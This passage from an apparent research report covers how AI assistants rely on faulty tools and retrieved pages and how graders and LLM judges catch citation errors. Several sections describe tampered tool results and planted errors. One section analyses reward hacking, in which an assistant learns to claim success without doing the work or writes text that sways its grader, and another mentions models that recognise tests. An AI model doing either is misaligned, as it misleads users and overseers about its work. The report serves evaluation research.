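| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Fact-checking (FEVER), Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Arithmetic word problems, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

In every row, misleading evidence did more harm than no evidence. For the search tasks, the researchers replaced the requested text with paragraphs from other pages. For the arithmetic tasks, they shifted the calculator's whole-number results by roughly 10%. The effect is clearest for GPT-4o, which could answer many of the questions from memory but scored almost zero when the tool kept returning unhelpful text.

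An assistant can score low in this study without repeating anything false. Given misleading evidence, GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its eight permitted steps, so it may often have kept searching until it ran out. That is a serious failure, but a different one from repeating false information. The tests with a specific false booking or store are better evidence that assistants repeat what a faulty tool returns.

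The misleading text also had to persist across searches to make the model do worse than it did without evidence. Qwen2.5-7B scored 22.3 without evidence. It scored 39.1 when only its first search led to the wrong page and later searches worked, and 9.5 when every search was limited to pages on related topics that lacked the answer.

Filtering out bad search results helps only if the assistant can answer without them. The researchers tried a filter that ran each search twice and discarded the results unless they largely agreed. It let no misleading text through in tests with Qwen2.5-7B. When 70% of the results were misleading, the filter raised that model's score by 5.9 points but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by 4.8. Llama-3.1-8B had scored only 2.9 with no evidence, so it did poorly when the filter discarded its results.

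### True pages that answer another question

An assistant can also answer wrongly when every page it retrieves is accurate. *Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes a question about how many new academic staff joined the University of Hong Kong in 2024. The correct answer is 123, but one search result correctly gives the 2023 figure, 108. Tongyi DeepResearch, a model from Alibaba, answered 108. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given the same evidence, answered 123.

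The researchers took 100 questions from each of four benchmarks and altered one detail in each question, such as a year or the relation between two people, so that the answer changed. For each one, they wrote ten pages that answered the altered question, mixed them with ordinary search results, and then asked the original question. The search returned the ten results that best matched it, whether added or ordinary. Three models each answered every question three times with the added pages and three times without.

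Across the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the added pages reduced accuracy by an average of 5.9 percentage points. Tongyi DeepResearch's accuracy on XBench fell the most, from 69.3% to 52.0%, and 27.0% of its answers matched the altered question. Gemini 3 Flash fell only from 74.3% to 71.0% on the same benchmark. In a sample of traces, the added pages always appeared in both models' search results, but Tongyi DeepResearch opened at least one of them in 74 of 100 runs and Gemini 3 Flash did so in two.

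The fall was statistically significant at the usual 95% level in only six of the 12 combinations, and Gemini 3 Flash improved from 43.0% to 52.3% on one benchmark. In one run on that benchmark, the original question asked for the main character of a video game, and the altered question asked for the game's name. The model used the added page to identify the game and then named the character correctly. The added pages were also not always accurate. When people audited 40 altered questions, they could confirm the new answer for only 34, though all 40 answers were wrong for the original question.

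A good support check can catch this kind of error, because a page about 2023 does not support a claim about 2024. If the check compares the answer with what the tool returned, it cannot catch the false revenue figure in ToxicBench. The assistant relied on its source in both cases, but misapplied it only in the Hong Kong example.

When GPT-5 mini was told to state exactly what each piece of evidence supported before using it, the share of its answers that matched the altered question fell from 20.7% to 14.3%. Accuracy with the added pages hardly changed, going from 52.0% to 53.7%, so some answers that no longer matched the altered question must have been wrong in another way.

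### Reliance and robustness

Tests of reliance and tests of robustness reward opposite behaviour. If a search tool returns a false opening year for the Golden Gate Bridge, an assistant that repeats it passes a reliance test but fails a robustness test. The results are reversed if the assistant ignores the tool and gives the correct year, 1937, from memory.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, partly separate these goals by first finding out what each model can answer without a tool. They tested 14 models with altered results from web search, a second language model that summarised documents, and a program that ran code. For plausible false values, the average rates were:

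| Tool | Adopted the false value | Adopted it when the model could answer correctly alone |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Document summaries | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code for arithmetic | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The last column is better evidence of excessive trust, since the false value replaced an answer the model could have gotten right. Even so, deferring to a search tool is often sensible. A model that can correctly name a current officeholder may still be right to accept a search result that names someone new, because officeholders change. Deferring is harder to justify when the fact cannot change. All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several answered Albert II after receiving altered search results.

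The conflict largely disappears if the grader stops reducing each run to a pass or a fail. For every faulty run, it can record three things separately:

- **Followed:** did the assistant present the false value as true?
- **Checked:** did it look for new evidence after receiving the value?
- **Reported:** did it tell the user about the conflict?

Here is an invented set of 100 runs in which the search tool returns 1940 but another page gives 1937:

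| What the assistant did | Followed | Checked | Reported | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered 1940 | yes | no | no | 40 |
| Opened the other page but still answered 1940 | yes | yes | no | 10 |
| Said that the search tool gave 1940 but the other page gave 1937 | no | yes | yes | 20 |
| Opened the other page and answered 1937 | no | yes | no | 10 |
| Answered 1937 without checking | no | no | no | 20 |

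The false value appears in the answer in 70 runs, so the assistant used the tool's result at least that often. In 50 of those runs, it misled the user. In the other 20, it reported the conflict, which counts in its favour on both measures because it used the result without presenting it as true. In the last 20 runs, the year was right but probably came from memory. If the assistant cited the search tool for 1937, the citation was false, and a test that scored only the year would not detect that.

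ToxicBench counts a check only if the assistant obtains new evidence relevant to the task, and it separately records whether that evidence was false. An answer counts as reporting a conflict only if it names a specific problem, because a general warning leaves the user unsure what to doubt. Cautious language is also a poor sign that an assistant will act cautiously. In experiments by Zhang, Wan and colleagues, runs that began with more hedging were more likely to fail.

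The grader should look for a warning about the false result in the assistant's answer, not in its reasoning. Yang and colleagues found cases where an assistant questioned a result in its reasoning, and sometimes included the correct value there, but then gave the false one in its answer without a warning.

The grader also needs matching runs with true results, because an assistant that rejected everything its tools returned would never repeat a false value but would be useless. In the study by Yang and colleagues, instructions to verify results reduced adoption of false results for all three tools and largely preserved accuracy when the results were correct.

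Robustness scores should include only cases where the assistant could have detected the tool's error. If a weather tool returns 25°C for Mumbai instead of 31°C and the assistant has no other source, it should report 25°C and name the tool. Counting that answer as a failure would reward guessing.

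## Testing the grader with planted errors

Every method so far needs a grader to score the answer or the trace, and graders make mistakes too. Mutation testing can measure how many: a researcher plants one error in a copy of each sound answer or trace and counts the copies that the grader rejects. Suppose an assistant opened two pages about the Golden Gate Bridge and reported its opening year and its cost, with a citation for each. The researcher could plant any of these errors:

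- Swap the two citations, so that each leads to the wrong page.
- Add an invented finding, such as a 2019 survey of the bridge's foundations.
- Delete a sentence saying that the sources disagree about the cost.
- Add "I confirmed the date on the bridge authority's website", although the trace has no such tool call.

### Why a mutation score needs a false-alarm rate

Suppose grader A receives 100 answers with one planted error each, along with the 100 sound originals as clean controls. It rejects 90 of the altered answers, so its mutation score is 90/100, or 90%. But it also rejects 60 of the originals, so its false-alarm rate is 60%. Grader B catches only 75 of the errors but rejects just five originals. The last column assumes that one in ten of the answers they grade in practice is wrong:

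| Grader | Mutation score | False-alarm rate | Share of rejected answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| B | 75% | 5% | 63% |
| Rejects everything | 100% | 100% | 10% |

Grader A has a higher mutation score than grader B, but most of the answers A rejects are sound. A program that rejects every answer gets a perfect mutation score.

A stricter count avoids this problem by treating a mutant as killed only if the grader rejects it and accepts the original. Grader A accepted only 40 originals, so it killed at most 40 mutants. Grader B killed at least 70.

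The false-alarm rate also depends on which controls are used. On SSCBench, a judge wrongly flagged most of the runs in which a tool had returned a false result but the assistant had not adopted it, a problem that normal runs alone would not have revealed.

### Planted errors that change nothing

If an answer cites one page for a bridge's opening year and another for its cost, and both pages give both facts, swapping the citations leaves each claim supported. The altered answer is an equivalent mutant, meaning that the change introduced no error, so a grader is right to accept it.

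Unlike a software test, a grader can reject an equivalent mutant by mistake, and that mistake is then counted as a catch. Suppose ten of the 100 altered answers are equivalent. Grader B accepts all ten, so its true score is 75/90, or 83%, instead of 75%. Grader A rejects six of the ten, as it does with other sound answers, so its true score is 84/90, or 93%, instead of 90%. Leaving equivalent mutants in the count therefore lowers the score of Grader B, the better grader, by about 8 points and Grader A's by about 3.

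### Seventeen kinds of planted error

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, tested graders of research assistants on 472 pairs of traces or reports. A language model made one small change to one version in each pair. The planted errors were of 17 kinds:

| Where | Planted error | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Repeats an earlier search instead of moving on | 29 |
| Reasoning | Sums up results without noticing what is missing | 40 |
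| Reasoning | Leaves out relevant evidence it has found | 36 |
| Reasoning | Invents a finding or a citation | 35 |
| Tool use | Calls the wrong tool | 11 |
| Tool use | Drops a condition of the request | 11 |
| Tool use | Puts a wrong value in a tool call | 28 |
| Tool use | Receives a result that does not match the call | 28 |
| Tool use | Credits a claim to a source that does not support it | 28 |
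| Tool use | States a fact that no source contains | 26 |
| Report | Neglects part of the question | 28 |
| Report | Drifts off the topic | 30 |
| Report | Gives a wrong or unsupporting citation | 26 |
| Report | Makes an important claim without evidence | 28 |
| Report | States a false or invented fact | 29 |
| Report | Has clumsy or ungrammatical writing | 30 |
| Report | Contradicts itself or loses its thread | 29 |

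Two annotators confirmed that each altered version had the intended error and that the original did not. They may still have approved some alterations that introduced no error (equivalent mutants). One altered version swaps the citations of two neighbouring sentences about the same investment model, and a source on that model could easily support both. The annotation screen pictured in the paper shows the two versions of the text without the cited sources.

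Fourteen language models acted as judges. In the main test, each judge scored the two versions separately on several qualities, such as coherence and factual accuracy. A judge was correct only if it gave the original a higher score, so a tie counted as a miss. These are the results for nine of the judges:

| Judge | Reasoning errors | Tool-use errors | Report errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
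| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 50.8% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 37.1% | 34.8% | 43.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% | 27.3% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0% | 43.2% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.6% | 20.5% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.0% | 20.5% | 27.0% |

The other five, Gemini 2.0 Flash and four smaller open models, scored below 8% on both reasoning and tool use.

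The judges did badly on the errors that matter most for cited answers. When a trace credited a claim to the wrong source or stated a fact that no source contained, the best judge, Claude Opus 4.7, preferred the original in 51.9% of pairs, and GPT-5.4 did so in 37.0%. When the reasoning invented evidence or left it out, no judge preferred the original in more than 38.0% of pairs. GPT-5.4 did much better when the error was using the wrong tool, preferring the original in 90.9% of pairs, but there were only 11 such pairs.

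These figures are hard to interpret because the results don't separate ties from cases where a judge preferred the faulty version. A judge that never ties and chooses at random would score about 50%. A judge that ties on half of the pairs and is right on 90% of the rest would score 45%, although its preferences would be far more useful. Some ties are also reasonable. One planted error changed "admits" to "admit" in a report, which a judge might notice without lowering a score out of five.

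Judges did better when they scored only the altered step or passage. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 24.1% to 55.4% on reasoning errors and from 32.5% to 56.9% on report errors. Reading the whole text worked better for a few errors, such as drifting off topic. But a grader in ordinary use doesn't know which step contains the error, so it has to judge them all. If false alarms were independent and occurred at a rate of 5% per step, it would wrongly flag at least one step in 79% of sound 30-step traces.

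### A grader that searches the trace

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru et al., 2026) describes a grader called Sauron that checks an assistant's work against a list of criteria. One model searches the trace and the final files and proposes claims about what they contain. A separate check compares each claim with its source, and Sauron accepts a verdict only if the verified claims support it. In one task, the assistant had to report spending at Amazon. Sauron found $1,147 in the saved report and $1,832.48 in the account data the assistant had retrieved, so the assistant failed the criterion that the two should match.

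The researchers compared Sauron with four other graders on 100 personal-assistant tasks, for which people had judged 2,586 criteria. Of these, 411 were about the assistant's process, such as whether it checked an account before reporting a total. The F1 scores below measure how well each grader identified the unmet criteria.

They also planted faults in other tasks, with 49 pairs for each of 13 kinds. In one kind, they deleted a tool call from the trace and kept the report that depended on it. In another, they added a claim about an action the assistant never took, and gave the control a true claim so that the extra sentence alone would not reveal the fault. All the graders used the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol:

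| Grader | Sees the trace | F1 on process criteria | Planted faults caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | yes | 0.97 | 97% | 2% |
| Gandalf | no | 0.90 | 52% | 43% |
| Gandalf, given the trace | yes | not reported | 74% | 7% |
| Archipelago | no | 0.88 | 58% | 50% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | yes | 0.82 | 78% | 42% |
| Autorubric | no | 0.77 | 51% | 68% |
| Autorubric, given the trace | yes | not reported | 84% | 13% |

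Gandalf reached 0.90 on process criteria even though it did not see the process. Sanayei and colleagues explain that some actions leave evidence in the final files, and that a grader can sometimes infer from the assistant's last message whether it did what the criterion required. That inference works as long as the message accurately reports what the assistant did.

The planted faults often created a mismatch between what the assistant reported and what it did, and Gandalf's advantage disappeared. Its detection rate was only nine points above its false-alarm rate. A grader that marked every criterion as met would have scored eight points, because "met" was the right verdict on both versions for one of the 13 kinds of fault.

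The false-alarm rates need care because the researchers counted a refusal to judge as an error on both versions. When they changed a stored value so that it no longer matched the trace, Autorubric with the trace scored −0.94 (its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate). Autorubric cannot see stored values, so it had little basis for telling the two versions apart. Giving both the same verdict would have scored zero, so the negative score probably means that it often declined to judge, which was the right response.

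Sauron's 97% does not contradict the low scores in *Time to REFLECT*. For each planted fault, Sauron had a criterion that named the behaviour to check, such as whether a particular call had succeeded. The judges in *Time to REFLECT* had to notice the error while rating general quality. Sauron's designers also built the planted-fault test, although they finalised its instructions before running it.

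Most of the benefit came from access to the trace. On a mixed set of ordinary criteria and planted faults, Sauron's F1 fell by 0.15 without the trace and by only 0.03 without the separate check of its claims.

### Correct details that look invented

A grader can also raise false alarms because it lacks the evidence an assistant used. In *NEIGHBOR*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested an assistant that uses documents and account records to answer residents' questions about things like repairs and service charges. An expert and a language-model judge each scored 350 answers from seven versions of the system. Both had a reference answer for each question, but neither saw what the assistant's tools had returned.

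The judge's instructions were to treat a contact, address, clause or amount as fabricated if the reference answer lacked it and the question did not imply it, but the expert accepted reasonable additions that did not contradict the reference. On avoiding fabrication, the judge's scores were lower than the expert's by 2.29 points out of 10 for answers from the versions with tools and by 0.68 points for answers without tools. As a result, the judge rated a version that could search only the documents highest, while the expert rated the full system highest.

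In one case, the reference answer to a question about a fee regulation left the rates to a separate policy. Three versions of the assistant gave the same rates per square metre. The expert scored each answer 8 for avoiding fabrication, but the judge scored each one 2 or 3, calling the rates invented.

The judge had no good reason to call the rates invented, but the expert had not confirmed them either. One of the three versions could not search the documents and may have found the rates in the records or answered from memory. A grader would need the tool results to tell which. A fair test of such a judge should also include controls with correct details that the reference answer lacks. If the reference answers were the only controls, this judge would seem to raise few false alarms.

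### Looking everywhere and still missing errors

Software testers often measure coverage, how much of a program their tests run. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, by Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), shows why high coverage is not enough when testing systems in which several agents share the work. In one airline system, an agent passes each request to either a question-answering agent or a seat-booking agent. The question-answering agent must not change seats. If a developer accidentally lifts that restriction, the agent still answers ordinary questions well, so a test that asks only ordinary questions will pass.

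Kahani and Bagherzadeh made 1,084 such changes to ten systems. They counted only the changes that a complete set of tests, covering every permission and restriction, could detect, so that set caught 100% by definition. Another set, which targeted every agent and at least one tool for each agent that had any, caught only 56.0% of the changes in how agents and tools interacted and 50.3% of the changes that led an agent to make a forbidden tool call.

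A grader can open every citation and read every step without catching the errors. Hu and colleagues' word-matching test compared all 16 false claims with their passages and accepted every one. A mutation score can expose this failure because it measures the share of planted errors a grader catches, whereas coverage measures only how much it checked.

Because the agents' behaviour varied from run to run, Kahani and Bagherzadeh ran each test three times and counted a change as caught only if at least two runs differed from the usual result. Language-model judges vary too, so a single rejection may be due to chance.

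### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

Planted errors are useful because the researcher knows where they are. People have to find natural errors before counting them, so any error that everyone overlooks is left out of the count.

Some planted errors closely resemble real ones. Wang and colleagues also examined errors that research assistants had made on their own. One assistant claimed that "recent large-scale genomic experiments" confirmed its answer about fruit flies, although it had found no such experiments. The editing model planted a similar error in a trace about tax rates by adding an invented study attributed to the US Congressional Budget Office.

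But the edit also cut the phrase "U.S. federal taxes" in half and left two broken sentences. A judge could mark that trace down for its grammar without noticing the invented study. The mutation score would then overstate how well the judge detects fabrication.

Natural errors can also be larger or less localised than planted ones. One natural report on Canadian weapons policy broke down into strings of repeated words, which any judge should notice. Another gave exact market shares for video-editing programs and cited five pages for them at once, mostly overviews and reviews. No single edit would turn a sound report into that one, so its flaws are harder to imitate than a swapped citation.

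A grader's overall score also depends on the mix of errors. GPT-5.4 scored 90.9% on wrong tools and 37.0% on claims that their sources did not support. It would score 64% overall if the two were equally common, but 42% if unsupported claims made up nine in ten errors. Researchers usually choose how many errors of each kind to plant, so an overall score does not predict how many natural errors a grader will catch unless natural errors occur in the same proportions.

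Sanayei and colleagues also tested Sauron on 148 traces in which people had marked 841 natural errors. Sauron found 73% of the marked locations in one group of traces and 43% in the other, or 44% and 10% if it also had to name the right kind of error. These rates are much lower than 97%, but the task was also harder, because Sauron had to search each trace for 21 kinds of error and locate them. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference comes from the errors being natural.

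### When the grader's score trains the assistant

A grader's mistakes matter most when its scores are used as training rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many responses, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A grader that misses some false claims of completed work will score the assistant too high in an evaluation, but if it supplies the reward, training can make those false claims more common.

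Suppose an assistant succeeds at a share *h* of its tasks when it does the work, and otherwise admits failure and earns nothing. It could instead always claim success without doing the work. If the grader catches a share *d* of false claims and rejects a share *f* of sound work, pretending earns more when

1 − *d* > *h*(1 − *f*)

Suppose *h* is 70%. At Gandalf's rates without the trace, pretending earns a reward 48% of the time and honest work 40%, so training would favour pretending. At Sauron's rates, pretending earns a reward 3% of the time and honest work 69%. This is only an illustration, because the published rates are averages over many kinds of fault. But it shows that false alarms also make pretending more attractive, by reducing the reward for honest work.

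Even selecting among finished answers can exploit a grader's mistakes, because a faulty answer needs only one undeserved high score to win. This happened when Gao and colleagues let an automatic checker pick the best of four answers. In *Time to REFLECT*, judges also became less accurate when they had to pick the original from a group with four to seven faulty versions.

A good mutation score before training is not enough, because the assistant's errors change as it learns. Developers should repeat the test during training and add errors that people find in the assistant's highest-scoring answers. Sanayei and colleagues have not yet used Sauron as a reward, and they caution that their planted faults do not show how well it would work against a model trained to exploit it. Such a model might, for instance, write text in its files that influences the grader.

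## What can be known when the process is hidden

Someone testing a chatbot from the outside sees an answer and a few links. A researcher with a downloaded model can delete pages, read word probabilities and alter the model's internal computation. Both may want to know whether the answer came from the cited page, but only the researcher can run most tests of reliance.

### Six kinds of access

| What the grader has | Tests it permits | What stays unknown |
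|---|---|---|
| The answer and its citations | Checking links and support | Whether the assistant opened the page |
| Control over the sources | Removing or altering pages, returning false tool results, inventing facts | How the assistant produced its answer from the original sources |
| The full trace | Checking which calls ran and whether a value matches a result | Whether the assistant used a result it received |
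| Stated reasoning | Looking for admissions, such as a plan to find a page for a remembered date | Whether the account is accurate and complete |
| Token probabilities | Measuring how much a page changes the likelihood of the answer | Whether the assistant used a page that only repeats what it remembers |
| Model internals | Copying or disabling parts of the computation | Whether the finding holds for other models and questions |

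A grader can have almost any combination of these kinds of access. For example, a developer who supplies an assistant's documents controls the sources but may never see its reasoning. Control over the sources is most useful when the grader also has the trace, because the grader can then alter a page and confirm that the assistant received the altered version.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic reveal

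OpenAI and Anthropic both offer their models through an API, which lets other software use them. A developer using OpenAI's search tool gets a record of each search, usually with the query, and of each page that a reasoning model opens or searches within. According to OpenAI's *Web search*, the developer can also request the addresses of all the pages the model consulted, which often outnumber the citations. The list includes live data feeds for sport, weather and finance. If an answer gives today's temperature and cites a weather page, a grader can see whether the model also had a feed to draw on.

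Anthropic's search tool returns the query and each result's address, title and date, but Anthropic encrypts the text of the pages, according to its *Web search tool*. The only readable page text is an extract of up to 150 characters for each citation. An extract that short can show an opening date, but often not whether the next sentence qualifies it.

In newer versions of the tool, Anthropic's model Claude can write a short program that filters the search results, and then reads only the program's output. A page can therefore appear in the log even though none of its text reached the model. Developers can also leave these filtered results out of the log.

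OpenAI doesn't return the text of its models' reasoning. Developers can pass the reasoning back to the model in a later request, but they can't read it. They can ask for a summary instead. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a reply to JD42 quotes documentation that lists "concise" and "detailed" summary settings, which not every model supports.

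A grader can decide some cases even from an incomplete log. Anthropic states that Claude normally answers questions about established facts directly and searches when the information is recent or may have changed. If someone asks when the Golden Gate Bridge opened and the log contains no search and no documents, the answer came from memory. It is harder to tell where an answer came from when the assistant searched and found a page that agrees with what it remembers.

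### Three assistants that cite the same page

Imagine three assistants that all remember 1937 as the year the bridge opened. Each receives a page that gives the same year.

- **The Reader** always takes the year from the page.
- **The Rememberer** always answers from memory and then looks for a page that matches.
- **The Checker** answers from memory unless the page disagrees, in which case it follows the page.

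| What the grader does | Reader | Rememberer | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the page alone | 1937 | 1937 | 1937 |
| Changes the year on the page to 1940 | 1940 | 1937 | 1940 |
| Removes the page | Declines, or 1937 from memory | 1937 | 1937 |

When the page and the assistant's memory agree, the Reader, the Checker and the Rememberer all give the same answer with the same citation. The Rememberer fails the substitution test, but the Reader and the Checker both pass. Passing therefore shows how an assistant responds to changed evidence, not how it produced its original answer. Removing the page doesn't reliably separate the Reader from the Checker either, because a Reader without its page may fall back on memory.

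This problem affects a large share of real results. In *Cited but Unused*, the substitution test reached a decision on 426 claims by Qwen2.5-7B. They divide as follows:

| What the model did | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the original value | 35 | 8% |
| Followed the altered passages, and could not give the original value without passages | 200 | 47% |
| Followed the altered passages, but could give the original value without passages | 191 | 45% |

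The 200 claims very probably came from the passages in the original run too, since the model had no other apparent source for them. For the 191, the model could have acted like the Reader or the Checker. The study's 8.2% rate for answers from memory counts only the cases where the model acted like the Rememberer, so the true rate in the original run could be much higher.

Some models compare the page with their memory. Qwen2.5-14B often reported the altered date and added that it remembered a different one. It had both dates available, but that doesn't prove that it started from memory when the page and its memory agreed.

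### Is it enough that the answer follows the page?

For many users, a Checker is good enough because its answer changes when the source changes. If the bridge's toll goes up and the page has the new price, the Checker reports the new price, though it may be a stretch to call this reliance. Its agreement with the page may also be useful as a second opinion, provided that the assistant did not learn the fact from an older copy of the same page.

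However, the Checker has to notice the disagreement. The Golden Gate Bridge opened to pedestrians on May 27, 1937, and to cars the next day. Suppose a page gives both dates and someone asks when the bridge opened to traffic. A Checker that remembers "May 27, 1937" may find that date on the page, see no conflict and give the wrong day. A Reader looking for the answer on the page would be more likely to get it right.

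A page may also contain nothing about the question. The Checker then has no claim to disagree with, so it answers from memory and may cite the page anyway. A support check will catch this error, so it is worth running one even on an assistant that passes every substitution test.

An assistant might follow the page on small differences but ignore it on large ones. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, kept the original date more than three times as often when the false date was over a century off as when it was a few years off. An assistant may also be more likely to ignore a court ruling or drug trial that overturns what most texts say. To find out whether it will follow such sources, a grader has to test it with surprising claims as well as slightly altered dates.

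Some people besides developers tracing an error need to know where an answer actually came from. A publisher that wants payment when an assistant uses its reporting gains little from learning that the assistant would have followed its article if the article had said something different.

### What 60 clean trials can establish

Repeated tests can limit how often an assistant ignores its sources. Suppose a grader runs 60 independent substitution tests and the assistant never answers from memory. If it did so in a share *p* of such cases, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

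*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 60 trials, this gives 4.9%. A common shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of trials, which gives 5%.

| Trials | Answers from memory | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |

The limit applies only to questions like those in the test. If all 60 questions are about the opening dates of bridges, they reveal little about drug doses. The trials also have to be independent. Asking one question 60 times gives a limit for that question only, and 60 questions based on six web pages provide less information than 60 questions each based on a different page.

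Undecided answers reduce the number of useful trials. If the assistant gives neither the original value nor the altered one in 12 of the 60 trials, the limit based on the remaining 48 is 6.1%. Even this limit holds only if the assistant answered from memory no more often in the undecided trials than in the others.

The calculation also limits only the answers from memory that the test can detect. Suppose half of an assistant's answers from memory are like the Checker's, which it drops as soon as the page disagrees. The test will miss those, so 60 clean trials put the limit on all answers from memory at nearly 10%. If more than half are like the Checker's, the limit is higher, and the test can't show how common they are.

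Finally, the assistant must not recognise the test. Some models notice edited passages, and an assistant that treats suspicious pages differently from ordinary ones may follow all 60 altered pages but behave differently for real users. More trials of the same kind do not fix this.

### Pages and facts the grader controls

An outside grader can't edit the pages a commercial assistant finds on the open web, but can publish a test page and use the API to restrict the search to that website. Both companies let developers limit searches to chosen sites, and OpenAI allows up to 100. It is worth checking the source list to confirm that the restriction worked, because *ChatGPT-interpreted vs Raw*, a set of informal notes, reports that one tester found it "non-functional".

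A grader can also bypass web search. Anthropic's *Search results* explains that developers can supply their own search results, which Claude cites as it cites web pages. The grader then knows what text the model received and can run the question again with a page removed or a date changed. The grader cannot do this with Claude's own web results, because the API rejects a saved conversation if anyone has modified the encrypted text. Selvam and Ghosh could rewrite pages in GPT-5.4's saved conversations, so whether a grader can edit web results depends on the product and on how the researcher connects the search.

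When the grader supplies the pages, the results apply to the model but not necessarily to the whole product. In the product, the company's search engine chooses and orders the pages, and the chat app may add instructions that the API doesn't. An assistant that faithfully uses a clean page from the grader might still answer from memory when its usual search returns ten cluttered ones.

Invented facts can show whether an assistant used a source, because it cannot have learned them elsewhere. For example, the grader writes a page about a bridge that does not exist, includes an opening date, and asks the assistant when the bridge opened. If the assistant reports that date, the date came from the page. The invented value should be hard to guess, so a full date or a contract number is better than a year.

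The grader can also mark individual pages with invented details, which helps where deletion fails because two pages both give 1937. It adds a different invented contract number to each page and asks the assistant for both the opening year and the number. The number in the answer identifies a page the assistant used for the number, but the year may still have come from the other page or from memory.

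This test uses invented facts, so it doesn't show what the assistant does when it thinks it already knows the answer. An assistant that normally acts like the Rememberer has no memory of a fictional bridge to draw on, so it may read the page for this test even if it usually wouldn't.

Facts newer than the training data have the advantage of being true. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's knowledge cutoff is April 30, 2026, so its training should not have included a football score from that August. The fact also has to be unpredictable. A toll increase is a poor choice because operators often announce it long in advance, and the model may have read the announcement.

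A correct answer about a new event shows that the assistant used some outside source, but it may not be the one cited. For example, a game's score could have come from OpenAI's sports feed and the citation from a news site. Results for new facts also do not carry over to old ones. Claude is meant to search for current information and answer questions about established facts from memory, so a test that uses only recent events would make it look more dependent on sources than it is.

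### How one model decides to cite

Researchers who can download a model can study how it processes a source to produce an answer. In activation patching, they run the model on two inputs, copy some of the numbers it computes in one run into the other, and see how the output changes. If copying numbers from a run with a citation makes the model cite in a run where it otherwise would not, those numbers affect whether it cites.

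In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Ian van Dort and Maria Heuss gave short factual questions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. They asked each question twice, once with a sentence that contained the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with a similar sentence about something else. They told the model to cite the supplied sentence only for information taken from it.

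After the answer, the model could either open a citation with a square bracket or end the sentence with a full stop. The researchers measured its preference for the bracket over the full stop in the run with the relevant document, in the run with the irrelevant one, and after copying numbers from one to the other:

score = (patched − irrelevant) ÷ (relevant − irrelevant)

A score of 1 means the copied numbers fully reproduced the preference from the run with the relevant document, and a score of 0 means they had no effect.

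Many parts of the model contributed to the decision, including attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. Disrupting a single important head could remove over 60% of the preference for citing, but restoring a single head typically recovered only 10% to 30% of it.

In an early step, the model appeared to mark "Uganda" in the question as a name that also appears in the document. The word is the same in both runs, but copying the model's internal numbers at that word from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citation. The internal numbers at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the strongest influences on the citation. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that the process that determines whether the model cites may run alongside the one that produces the answer.

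Such a separation would help explain why the larger models in *Cited but Unused* attached citations to remembered claims about as often as to claims from the passages. But the experiment doesn't show that the name match is shallow. The irrelevant documents were about other subjects, so a model that carefully judged each document's relevance would also have used the name. A document about Uganda that doesn't mention its capital would have been a better test.

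The researchers also didn't trace how the model produced the answer, so they can't say whether answering and citing share components. They studied one fairly small model with one short document per question, and for the patching they used only questions with the same sentence structure.

They did show that the components they found control citing. Strengthening them by 20% restored more than 90% of the citations the model had wrongly left out. Weakening another set to 60% of its normal strength removed nine of 13 citations to irrelevant documents. On harder questions that came with several documents, strengthening the components raised the share of answers with exactly the right citations from 0.1% to 2.4%. Across the full set of simple questions, strengthening them also slightly increased wrong citations, so at least part of the effect came from the model citing more.

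### Where evidence acts inside a model

Researchers can also try to find the parts of a model that carry evidence to the answer. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) looked for these parts in Pythia-410M, a very small open model. They gave it long strings of symbols, for example 50 Bs followed by 150 Cs, and then reversed the proportions. Neither string had a correct answer, and the researchers measured only how the change shifted the model's preference between two possible answer words.

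Depending on how they arranged the symbols, disabling between one and 12 of the model's 384 attention heads removed 65.5% to 91.6% of that shift. They then gave the model 16 reports in ordinary language, such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed", and asked whether more of them supported one state than the other. Disabling eight heads they had chosen using only symbols lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points for eight random heads from the same layers.

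The equivalent test for a cited answer would be to leave the page in place and disable the heads that normally carry its effect. If the answer changed to "I don't know", the model had probably been using the page. If it stayed the same, other heads might still have carried the information, just as a second page can supply it when a researcher deletes the first. The result also depends on layout, since heads chosen for one arrangement of symbols sometimes had little or no useful effect in another. Li and colleagues did not test a case where the evidence competes with a remembered fact, which is the case a grader most needs to resolve.

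### Whether stated reasoning reveals the source

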